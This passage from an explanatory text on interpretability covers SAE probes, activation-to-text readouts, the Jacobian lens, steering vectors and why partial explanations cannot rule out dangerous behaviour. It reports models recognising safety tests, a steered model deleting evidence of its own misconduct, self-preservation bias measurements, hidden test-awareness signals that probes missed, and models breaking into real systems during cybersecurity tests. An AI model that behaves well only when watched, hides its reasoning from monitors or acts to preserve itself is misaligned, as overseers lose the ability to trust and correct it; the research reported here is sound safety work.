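SAEs once looked like a more general way to get robust predictions, because they don't require anyone to propose an algorithm first. A probe that uses a model's whole activation vector can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. If SAE features match the concepts a model uses, a probe restricted to a few of those features should pick up fewer accidental patterns.

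In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on Gemma 2 9B, one of the company's open models. The task was to detect whether a user was asking for something harmful. They trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts, some with jailbreaks added, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as requests for synonyms of the words in a dangerous request.

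The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. A probe that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. With about 20 features, it fitted them and did well on similar prompts but distinctly worse on the new ones, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Ordinary probes also got worse when they had to use the SAE's approximation of the activations, so the SAE had apparently lost some of the relevant information. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a study of many more datasets, also found that SAEs had no consistent advantage over good simple methods.

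After these and other disappointing results, the DeepMind team gave SAE research a lower priority. The SAEs did help reveal that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. A probe might have learned to detect this formatting instead of harmful content.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disputed what the experiment shows about SAEs. He argued that even a perfect dictionary of human concepts might not give better probes, because a classifier that depends on only a few concepts won't necessarily generalise better. He also doesn't count an ordinary probe as interpretability when people use only its classifications. On that view, the results are bad news for interpretability in general, since a method that involves no understanding worked. Another commenter pointed out that the model's own concept of harm may differ slightly from the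 one in the dataset. A feature for the model's concept could then predict the model's behaviour well even if it predicted the dataset's labels poorly.

This last point may partly explain why Huang and colleagues got a better result. They predicted the model's success from activations they had shown to affect its answers, whereas Smith and colleagues predicted a property of the user's prompt from features chosen by how well they matched the labels. Smith and colleagues' results are strong evidence against using SAEs as classifiers, but weaker evidence about whether knowing a model's mechanism helps predict its behaviour.

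### Turning activations into text

Two methods from 2026 give up on describing the mechanism and instead try to report what a model is representing at a given moment. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained language models to describe activations in ordinary English. Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so there is nothing to compare the output with. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that the team therefore trained a second model to work backwards from the description. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) works like this:

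1. Researchers record the vector $h$ that the model has computed at one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through.
2. A copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives this vector in place of one of the tokens in its prompt. It writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a vector $\hat{h}$.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make $\hat{h}$ close to $h$. It also adjusts the reconstructor to bring the two closer.

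The score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always produced the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

This formula doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the two copies could invent a private code. In some early experiments the text became gibberish while the score went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues now start by training both copies on summaries of the original text written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. That alone gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raises it to 0.6 to 0.8. To check for hidden codes, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. The score fell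 only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Some claims in the descriptions are false. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme about a hungry rabbit, the descriptions correctly mentioned a rabbit but also quoted a line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", that wasn't in the prompt. For a passage about Korean history, a description named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Deleting a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to test any single claim. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the score improved.

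People can check these errors against the prompt, but they can't use it to check claims about what the model believes or intends, which are usually the claims they care about.

### Whether the descriptions predict anything

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on five kinds of question where they knew what information the activation should contain. Scores improved during training, though sometimes only a little. On one classification test, the NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83 to 86 percent. They acknowledge that a language model that could read the whole prompt would probably score high on all five. The tests therefore show that the descriptions contain real information, but not that people need an NLA to get it.

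A harder case is whether a model suspects that someone is testing it. Models sometimes behave differently when they suspect a test, and they may not mention their suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted the response as "aware" if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing tests. They flagged more than 5 percent of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion.

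Someone reading the prompt might also recognise an exam question as a test, so this comparison alone isn't enough. A better comparison used steering vectors to push the model towards or away from the idea that it was being tested. A person who saw only the prompts could not have told these runs apart, yet the number of "aware" responses rose and fell as expected on all six evaluations the team tried. However, the percentages don't measure the absolute level of awareness. In a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected less awareness than the model openly expressed, apparently because 50 tokens were too small a sample of a response several thousand tokens long.

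NLAs have also led researchers to a prediction they could check against independent evidence. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and before anything in the prompt gave an obvious reason for it. This made the team suspect that the training data contained questions translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. They looked for such data and found it.

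The method takes a lot of compute. Training an NLA for Gemma-3-27B, a medium-sized open model, took a day and a half on 16 specialised processors, not counting the initial training on summaries. The NLA uses hundreds of tokens to describe each activation, so describing the activation at every token becomes impractical for texts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### The Jacobian lens

A method that needs less computation produces a list of words instead of sentences. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, introduced this method, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. An older method, the logit lens, applies the model's final table $W_U$ to the activations in a middle layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing. This works fairly well near the end of the model but poorly earlier, because the skipped layers change how the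 model represents things.

The J-lens estimates what the remaining layers do on average. If someone slightly changes the vector $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, the final vectors at that position and later ones change slightly too. A Jacobian is a grid of numbers that records how much each entry of the second vector changes for a small change in each entry of the first. Anthropic's researchers averaged these grids over many positions in 1,000 texts:

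$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

To read an activation, they use this average in place of all the later layers:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The words at the top of the list are those the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. Averaging over many texts picks out concepts the model could express in general, rather than words that happen to follow in one text.

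The words can reveal steps that never appear in the answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, "21" topped the list first, then "42" in later layers, and finally the answer, "49". For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list for Claude Sonnet 4.5 included "spider". When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps changed the answer to the one that fit the new word 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

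The J-lens directions account for at most 10 percent of the variation in the activations but have a disproportionate effect on reasoning. The researchers made separate probes for the unstated concepts and split each probe into a part the J-lens covers and a part it doesn't. Swapping the first part changed the answer as expected in 61 percent of trials. Swapping the second part, which is much larger, did so in 28 percent. That rate fell to 6 percent when the researchers stopped the change from reaching the J-lens directions in later layers.

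*A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) compares language models to the brain, using the global workspace theory from neuroscience. People can describe and deliberately use only a small part of what their brains are doing. According to the theory, this part is in a shared workspace that many other processes can read. The J-lens seems to pick out something that plays a similar role in language models. For example, swapping "France" for "China" could change a model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. However, only 76 of 192 similar swaps gave the right new answer, or 101 at double strength.

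### What the word lists leave out

The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in one language, such as Spanish, and swapped the direction for that language with the direction for another, such as French. The experiments where the swap had no effect are the most useful for prediction.

| Task | Is "Spanish" in the list? | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Yes | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Yes | Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez |
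| Continue the passage | Yes | Still fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language | Yes | Still correct |

"Spanish" was in the list every time, but the model used that representation in only two of the tasks, so a concept can be in the list without affecting the answer. The model can also use information that isn't in the list. In another experiment, it broke lines of text at about the right width, which requires tracking their length, but numbers appeared in the list only when someone asked about the length. The J-lens also misses concepts that take more than one token to write, unless researchers extend it.

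It is less clear how well the method works on other models. Neel Nanda, whose commentary Anthropic published, reproduced some of the findings on an open-weight model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the older logit lens did better on that small 2019 model. The replication used 150 texts rather than 1,000, and the J-lens ranked the correct answer below thousandth place in the first seven layers.

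Later versions aim to make the readings more accurate. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* changes how errors accumulate when the Jacobians are calculated. It measures how often the unstated concept appears among the top ten words, using factual questions, foreign-language prompts, misspellings, rhymes and short passages that hint at a concept. The R-lens had no advantage in the smallest models but did better in all the others, most of all in the largest. For a question about the country where sushi originated, the R-lens found "Japan" at layer 2 and the J-lens at layer 14.

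Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, combined this improvement with a fix for positions in a text whose very noisy Jacobians spoil the average. Their J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster, and learns a weight for each, mostly discarding the bad clusters. It also filters out meaningless words. They report that it finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens, but they give no scores and present their short update as preliminary.

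The R-lens tests used only factual and foreign-language questions that the model could answer correctly. They measured how often the lens finds a step that researchers expected, but not whether a missing or unexpected word signals a mistake. Huang and colleagues did measure that for their own method.

### Forecasting the effects of training

Anthropic's researchers also used the workspace idea to predict the effect of a new kind of training. If a model reasons silently with the same representations it uses for things it might say, changing what it would say could change how it reasons. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect, but didn't train it to behave differently when nobody interrupted.

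The model's behaviour also improved when it was not interrupted. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the J-lens lists at those moments, and removing the corresponding representations undid most of the improvement. This is better evidence than a good explanation of a finished model, because the prediction was surprising and could easily have failed. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* agrees that the workspace idea seems to have made useful predictions, but warns that it is easy to read too much into an analysis made after the results are known.

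The forecast gave only the direction of the change. It didn't include the size of the improvement or which other behaviours might change, and developers would want to know both before training a model. Researchers have also used persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy, to identify training data likely to shift those traits.

### Telling a prediction from a plausible story

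An NLA description can run to several paragraphs, and a J-lens reading offers a list of words at every layer and every token. Someone who already knows what the model did will nearly always find something in them that fits. A fair test has to stop people from choosing the evidence afterwards. For example, to find out whether a readout helps to predict when a model will refuse a request, researchers could:

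1. Collect requests unlike the ones they used to develop the readout, including new jailbreaks.
2. Give one forecaster only the text of each request, and give another the text and the readout from just before the model answers.
3. Have both write down the probability of a refusal before the model produces its answer.
4. Let the model answer, and score each forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting a refusal as 1 and anything else as 0.

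A forecaster who gave a 0.9 probability that the model would refuse would score 0.01 if it refused and 0.81 if it didn't, so lower is better. The readout is useful only to the extent that it improves on the score of the forecaster who saw the text. Many impressive examples might show no improvement, because most people can work out that an animal that spins webs is a spider without looking inside a model.

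Extra text might make people guess better or more cautiously regardless of what it says. To test for this, researchers could give a third forecaster a readout from a different request. Heap and colleagues used random networks as a similar control for SAEs. An NLA needs one more control, because its verbalizer is a copy of the model it describes and may be guessing from what it already knows. Researchers could ask the same copy to make a forecast from the request's text alone.

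Huang and colleagues' experiment meets much of this standard, since they chose a method using familiar prompts and then scored it on changed ones. They compared the method with the model's confidence and with probes, but not with another model that reads the question and the answer. Such a model would probably do very well on the price questions, because it could work out the right answer itself. Examining a model's internals is more likely to be worthwhile on questions that no available person or model can reliably answer, but forecasts on those questions are also the hardest to check.

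## Controlling a model without understanding all of it

People can often change what a model does without being able to predict its behaviour, as Anthropic did with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Much of the work on control uses the same method. Researchers find a direction in the activations that is associated with a behaviour, shift the activations along it, and observe what the model does.

### Building a steering vector

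A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations while it runs. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, studies a common way to make one, called contrastive activation addition. For sycophancy, researchers would collect questions that each come with a sycophantic answer and a frank one, and then:

1. Run the model on question $i$ with the sycophantic answer, and record the activations $h_i^+$ at one layer, at the position of the answer.
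2. Do the same with the frank answer, and record $h_i^-$.
3. Subtract the second from the first, and average over all $N$ questions:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^+ - h_i^-\right)$$

4. When the model answers a new prompt, add the vector to the residual stream $x$ at that layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the model away from sycophancy. The vector is the mean of the sycophantic activations minus the mean of the frank ones, so researchers also call this method "difference of means". Two answers to the same question also differ in length, vocabulary and other incidental ways, and averaging helps cancel these differences out. Raj used between 204 and 900 pairs for each behaviour.

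The effect of a given $\alpha$ depends on how large the activations are. Adding a vector of length 10 hardly changes activations of length 500 but overwhelms activations of length 5. Raj therefore also reports the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the activations at that layer.

Representation engineering, which Zou and colleagues set out in 2023, takes patterns like these as its basic unit. Researchers start with a property of the whole model, such as honesty, and look for a pattern across many neurons that correlates with it. They don't need to know which circuit produces the pattern or which later components use it. In Woodward's terms, the pattern is a coarse variable, and the method works to the extent that finer details make no further difference to the model's behaviour.

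### Safety tests that the model recognised

The best-known use of steering in a safety assessment is in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which reports the company's tests of that model before its release. One set of tests had 100 invented scenarios in which an AI agent could gain by doing something wrong. In one, the agent could delete evidence of its own misconduct during a maintenance window, when nobody would be logging its actions. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11 percent of the scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none, but more than 80 percent of its responses mentioned that the scenario looked like a test, so it might have behaved well only because it recognised the tests.

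To find out, Anthropic's researchers tried to suppress the model's representation of being tested. They chose 14 vectors that seemed related to it. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four each came from a single pair of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt described an AI undergoing testing in a simulated conversation, and the second described an AI having a conversation with a user. The researchers subtracted one vector at a time, at every token.

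All 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often in the invented scenarios. Some also made it misbehave, in at most 8 to 9 percent of them. With the testing vector subtracted, the model did its routine work in one scenario and then deleted the incriminating files, which it had refused to do before. The effect was smaller or absent in two other sets of tests:

| Tests | Responses that mentioned a test | Misbehaviour without steering | Highest misbehaviour with steering |
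|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, says that in this case the tests had stopped working and interpretability researchers fixed them. It also says that Sonnet 4.5 deliberately chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's own account is more cautious and allows that recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles, which would not require any strategy to deceive.

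The 8 percent figure is the highest result from 14 vectors, at strengths the researchers chose to make the effects as large as possible without garbling the model's text. Most of the vectors gave between 0 and 5 percent. The figure also isn't an estimate of how often the model misbehaves when nobody is testing it. The results show that the model's good behaviour in some tests depended partly on representations related to testing, but not how much it depended on them.

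### Whether the vectors changed something else

Subtracting a vector could cause misbehaviour without affecting the model's suspicion that it is being tested. Subtracting too much might damage the model's reasoning, so that it takes whatever actions are available without considering whether they are wrong. The case of the deleted files shows some sign of this, because the steered model did not discuss the deletion, which Anthropic says is unusual when unsteered models misbehave in such scenarios.

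To check whether general damage to the model explained the results, the researchers steered with ten randomly chosen SAE features instead. These produced a smaller drop in mentions of tests and no misbehaviour. This is good evidence that general damage does not explain the effects of the original SAE features, because the random ones had the same length. It is weaker evidence about the four vectors from pairs of prompts, because the researchers did not standardise their lengths. The DeepMind team says a vector from pairs of prompts worked best.

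A vector may also combine several concepts. If one of the 14 represented partly suspicion and partly ethical behaviour, subtracting it would weaken both. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, because neither the prompts nor the features seem to refer to good or bad conduct, but cannot rule it out. Related concepts can be hard to separate. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that steering *gpt-oss-20b*, an open model from OpenAI, with features related to sycophancy raised its awareness of being tested about as much as steering it with features related to scheming.

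Steering a model in both directions is a useful check on whether a concept affects its behaviour. If suspicion of being tested restrains a behaviour, suppressing the suspicion should increase the behaviour and strengthening the suspicion should reduce it. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tried both on Qwen3-30B-Thinking, which had shown a self-preservation bias in 33.2 percent of cases. The rate fell to 22.4 percent with suspicion suppressed and to 27.0 percent with it strengthened. Because the rate fell in both cases, the change looks more like a side effect of steering than an effect of suspicion, though the model's results varied a lot and this may be noise.

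Anthropic also looked for the same link without steering. It sampled ten responses to each of the 100 scenarios from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved a little more often. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the activations of four of the features predicted misbehaviour better than chance, but only weakly. The features therefore seem to play some part in the model's ordinary behaviour, but most of the variation has other causes.

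It is also hard to tell whether steering removed the model's suspicion or only stopped the model from mentioning it. A model can suspect that it is being tested without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute on two later Claude models. When testers asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 percent of the time, up from 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. But it raised the possibility unprompted only 2.3 percent of the time, down from 11.0 percent.

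Donnelly and colleagues tried to build a case in which they would know whether a model had recognised a test. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to print the sign "§" in its answer whenever it recognised one, but not to mention this in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from the activations before it, using ten probes, 22 readouts based on the Jacobian lens, and a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of these methods predicted the sign reliably, even though the model mostly relied on obvious cues, such as a prompt that reads like an exam question.

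Anthropic could therefore say that representations related to testing had become more prominent during training and that suppressing some of them changed the model's behaviour. It could not explain how the model gets from recognising a test to refusing to delete a file, or why some of the vectors caused misbehaviour and others didn't.

### Directions for character traits

Persona vectors, introduced in 2025, apply the same arithmetic to character traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the process starts from a plain-language description of the trait. An automated procedure uses the description to obtain activations with and without the trait, and the persona vector is the difference between their means.

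The vector's main use is to repair unwanted personality changes, which can occur when a model is fine-tuned for another purpose. Subtracting the vector suppresses the trait without retraining. Developers can also monitor the trait as the model works by measuring how far its activations lie along the vector's direction. The same direction helps them screen training data, so they can anticipate unwanted changes before fine-tuning.

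One group of researchers made ten of these vectors, two for each dimension of the "Big Five" model of personality, and found that adding vectors together could control several traits at once. Researchers can do all this without knowing how a model comes to be sycophantic, but they must first name the trait they want to control.

### Whether better features give better control

A more careful account of a model's features does not necessarily lead to better control. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, compared methods for steering two small Gemma models and for detecting concepts in their activations. Prompting steered the models best, followed by fine-tuning. Difference of means, a simple method, was among the best at detecting concepts. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which describe a model's features more carefully, were not competitive at either task.

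In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench was unfair to SAEs. When they selected and labelled the features with a supervised procedure, SAEs steered nearly as well as LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added weights. The SAEs apparently contained good steering directions that were difficult to find. But a supervised procedure needs labelled examples, and anyone who has those can also calculate a difference of means without an SAE.

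Prompts can also change whether a model thinks it is being tested. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, Donnelly and colleagues' model printed its sign of test awareness in 5 percent of responses when the system prompt only identified the model. Adding that the interaction was a test raised this to 94.3 percent. Steering vectors had less effect than prompts. Prompts may be less effective at persuading a model that it is not being tested, because a tester could also write that a scenario is real.

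Neurons provide another set of directions, and they require no additional training. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control one behaviour, and that small sets of neurons could be steered. If most neurons are as easy to interpret as Cammarata believes, people could also understand what they are changing.

*CANS* (2026) presents a method that multiplies each neuron's activation by its own factor, where a factor of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged. The method estimates how much a small change to each neuron would raise the probability of the desired words. It weighs this benefit against a penalty for disturbing the model's other abilities, then divides a limited amount of change among the neurons accordingly.

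### Damage to other abilities

That cost matters because a vector that changes one behaviour usually affects others. Raj measured this in four models with seven to eight billion parameters each, for seven behaviours including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. For each behaviour, Raj first chose the layer where steering worked best, and then the strength with the largest effect that met a limit on lost ability:

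$$\min_k L_k(\alpha) \ge -\varepsilon$$

Here $L_k(\alpha)$ is the lower end of a 95 percent confidence interval for the change in accuracy on benchmark $k$, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable loss of accuracy. The three benchmarks covered academic knowledge, science questions and common sense. Raj then fixed the layer and strength and tested them on new questions.

The settings that changed behaviour most on the first set of questions also tended to do so on the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.945. But when the limit was a loss of one percentage point, only 37.5 percent of the chosen settings both changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on the new questions. That share rose to 72.7 percent with a limit of three points and 76.8 percent with five.

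Some of the failures at the one-point threshold may be due to chance. Suppose steering changes the result on 4 percent of 1,500 questions, half of them from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. Accuracy stays the same, but the confidence interval for the change extends about one percentage point either way, so a harmless setting could easily fail.

Settings that passed could also damage abilities outside the three benchmarks. Raj tested two of these, solving school mathematics problems and predicting the text of Wikipedia articles. So a developer who checks a few abilities learns little about the others. The effects on behaviour didn't always appear when the model wrote freely instead of choosing between two answers.

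An explanation of what else a direction affects could help here, but the angle between two vectors isn't enough to predict whether they will interfere. Raj found that similarity in direction predicted interference only modestly, and *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) cites earlier work in which putting the vectors at right angles did not eliminate interference. Later layers can still respond to the two directions in combination.

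Steering a model towards a harmless goal can also make it more willing to help with dangerous requests. Removing the part of the steering vector that overlaps with the model's refusal direction only partly solves this. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) uses optimisation to search for a direction that accounts for the lost safety, and removes that direction from the steering vector. The method finds the direction by its effects, so researchers don't first have to work out what it represents.

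### Prompts that respond the wrong way

A steering vector can work on average and still fail on many individual prompts. If it makes a behaviour 30 percentage points more likely on 60 percent of prompts and 20 points less likely on the rest, the average gain is 10 points. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that, in many of its datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the prompts.

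Part of the reason was that models prefer certain answers, such as "A" over "B" or "Yes" over "No", even when the training examples are balanced. A vector can pick up this preference along with the behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that the effects were also smaller when researchers added instructions for or against the behaviour to the prompt, and that vectors generalised best when a model already showed the behaviour without steering. Steering may therefore help least when the desired behaviour is far from what the model already does.

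In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to predict whether a vector would work, and found that steering was more effective when the differences $h_i^+ - h_i^-$ pointed in similar directions. Some behaviours may have no single direction. For example, if a model refuses dangerous requests and requests for private information through different mechanisms, the average direction might match neither. Checking whether the differences agree is easy and gives some warning of failure, though it doesn't identify the separate mechanisms.

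### Removing what a model knows

Developers sometimes want a model to lack certain knowledge, such as dangerous technical information. Unlearning methods change a trained model until it stops giving the relevant answers, but its weights may still contain the information. Further training or a different way of asking may then bring it back. Someone who only asks the model questions can't easily tell whether the knowledge is gone or just hidden.

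Steering has a simpler version of this problem. It leaves the weights unchanged, so the original behaviour returns whenever someone runs the model without the steering vector. Steering is therefore adequate for a company that runs the model on its own computers, but it doesn't protect a model that anyone can download.

It would help to know exactly where a model stores the information, but the tools for finding it have not been good enough. The DeepMind team reports poor results from using SAEs for unlearning. Anthropic has instead studied ways to control where a model stores knowledge during training. In one project, training confined dangerous knowledge to a chosen subset of the parameters so that developers could remove it afterwards. In another, training put the knowledge into separate modules that developers can switch on or off. These methods don't require anyone to work out how the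 model uses the knowledge, but any knowledge that ended up outside the chosen parameters or modules would remain.

Adding knowledge to a model is unreliable too. Researchers can train it on invented documents that all contain the same false claim, but Anthropic found that this only sometimes gives the model what looks like a genuine belief.

### Locating a mechanism and changing it

Knowing where a model stores a fact would seem to show where to edit it. Researchers used a method called causal tracing to locate facts. They added noise to the activations for the subject of a sentence, such as the Eiffel Tower, until the model no longer completed the sentence correctly. They then restored the original activations one place at a time. The model seemed to store the fact in the places where this brought back the right answer.

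In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing did not predict which layer was best to edit. Edits often succeeded in layers where the fact did not seem to be stored. This can happen because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a change in one layer can override what another contributes, even if we don't know which layer stores the fact.

*Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) found a similar mismatch for single neurons. Researchers often estimate a neuron's importance by calculating how much a tiny change in its activation would alter the output. Neurons that scored high on this measure tended to be the wrong ones for controlling behaviour. The neurons that did control it had almost no direct effect on the output when changed slightly, but a larger change could switch the behaviour, presumably by altering what later layers did. The importance scores can be correct for the model's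 normal operation but misleading for pushing the model far outside it.

A correct explanation of a component may not lead to the best way of changing the model. Ordinary fine-tuning had fewer side effects than the edit that Bushnaq and colleagues made by hand. Researchers therefore have to test control and understanding separately. A successful intervention shows that a direction affects the model's behaviour on the prompts tested. To predict which other prompts and abilities the intervention will affect, researchers need to know what later parts of the model do with that direction.

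In an experiment from May 2026, Anthropic's interpretability researchers collected ten groups of three to five features. The features in each group had similar descriptions, but only one changed the model's answer when suppressed. For a question about the colour of a sapphire, three features appeared to represent blue, judging by the words they promoted. The researchers could tell them apart only by looking more closely at what activated each feature and what it influenced later in the model. One of the three turned out not to be specific to blue.

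## Whether partial explanation is enough for safety

Showing that a mechanism caused a particular act takes detailed knowledge of only one small part of a model. When researchers swapped Haiku's "Texas" features for "California" ones, its answer changed, which showed that the model had used the "Texas" features to reach "Austin". They didn't need to know what else the model contained.

Showing that a model has no dangerous mechanism is much harder than showing that it has one. The mechanism could be in any part that nobody has examined, so the evidence has to cover the whole model and every input it might receive. Many claims that matter for safety are of this kind, such as the claim that a model has no hidden goal.

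The difference isn't absolute. Because of self-repair, someone who studies a single component may also need to check what other components do when it fails. People can also sometimes rule out an outcome without looking inside a model. For example, a model with no connection to the outside world can't send an email.

### Why averages can't show that a behaviour is absent

Suppose that one input in a million triggers a harmful behaviour, and that an explanation of the model leaves the trigger out. On that input, the explanation predicts the usual harmless output. It gives what the model actually does a probability about 22,000 times too low, which adds 10 to the loss, or 10 nats, the unit for losses that use natural logarithms. The effect on the average loss is

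$$10^{-6} \times 10 = 0.00001$$

The best SAE result described earlier raised a model's loss by 0.065, which is 6,500 times as much. An explanation with that much error could leave out thousands of such behaviours without anyone noticing. Even an error a hundred times smaller wouldn't show that this behaviour was absent.

Running the model on more random inputs is a slow way to find a rare trigger. If the trigger appears in one of every million inputs, a million random inputs have a 37 percent chance of missing it. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing it, a tester needs about three million, and has to recognise the behaviour when it appears. The test inputs also have to resemble the ones people will really use, because a trigger that is this rare in testing could be far more common in real use.

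Anthropic ran into the cost of ruling things out when it looked for cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the search:

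1. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents.
2. The scan had missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. When Anthropic checked these in August, it found a fourth incident.
3. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those.
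4. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

One incident was enough to show that such incidents could happen. To conclude there were no others, Anthropic had to search about 3,400 times as many transcripts as it had at first. That conclusion still depends on the first stage of the search flagging the right transcripts and on Claude reviewing them correctly, and it covers only what the models had already done.

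### Listing every feature

Safety researchers want to be able to say that "a model will never lie", which is a claim about the worst case over all inputs, whereas machine learning usually measures average performance. Nobody can go through all the inputs to a language model, but its parts are finite, and Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, suggests going through those instead. Olah hopes that researchers could cover all of the model's behaviour "in some sense" by enumerating a complete set of its features.

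Olah calls this vague and highly speculative, and the essay doesn't spell out a procedure. Roughly, one might look like this:

1. Break the activations at every layer into features, with nothing left over.
2. Work out what each feature represents and how it affects later ones.
3. Search the list for anything that could contribute to lying.
4. If there is nothing, conclude that no input can make the model lie, because an input can only activate features that are on the list.

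The first step is far from complete, since Anthropic found perhaps 3 percent of Claude 3 Sonnet's features. The second step would need very accurate descriptions. Even if only one description in a thousand were wrong, a list of a billion features would contain a million mistakes. A person who spent ten seconds on each entry would need more than 300 years without a break to get through the list.

A deeper problem with the fourth step is that a model might lie using only features that look harmless. A good assistant needs to represent what the user believes, what is true and how to write persuasively. Lying could be one way of combining these, and then no single feature on the list would be about lying. Checking combinations is much harder than checking individual features, since a billion features form about $5 \times 10^{17}$ pairs. Researchers would therefore need to understand the circuits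 as well as the features.

Olah suggests that the large number of features could be manageable if they are organised. Features often come in families whose members differ in only one or two respects. For example, curve detectors differ in orientation, and some language models have neurons for a particular token in a particular language. People can understand a large database without reading every entry, and they might understand a well-organised list of features in the same way. Features that do related things may also be more strongly connected, so researchers could use the weights to find the groups. If the same features appear in many models, researchers won't have to start again with each one.

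These patterns would make the list much easier to use, but a safety assurance also has to cover the features that don't fit any family. Olah drew most of the examples from image models and blamed superposition for the difficulty of finding similar structure in language models. If Cammarata is right that people can understand most neurons directly, that obstacle may be smaller than Olah thought in 2023. But the few percent of neuron poles that nobody yet understands could easily include a rare mechanism.

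AI systems could go through the list instead of people. Olah thinks this may be necessary, but worries about relying on one AI system to check whether another is safe. Both might fail for the same reason. As a compromise, AI could do most of the work and people could verify the important parts.

### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

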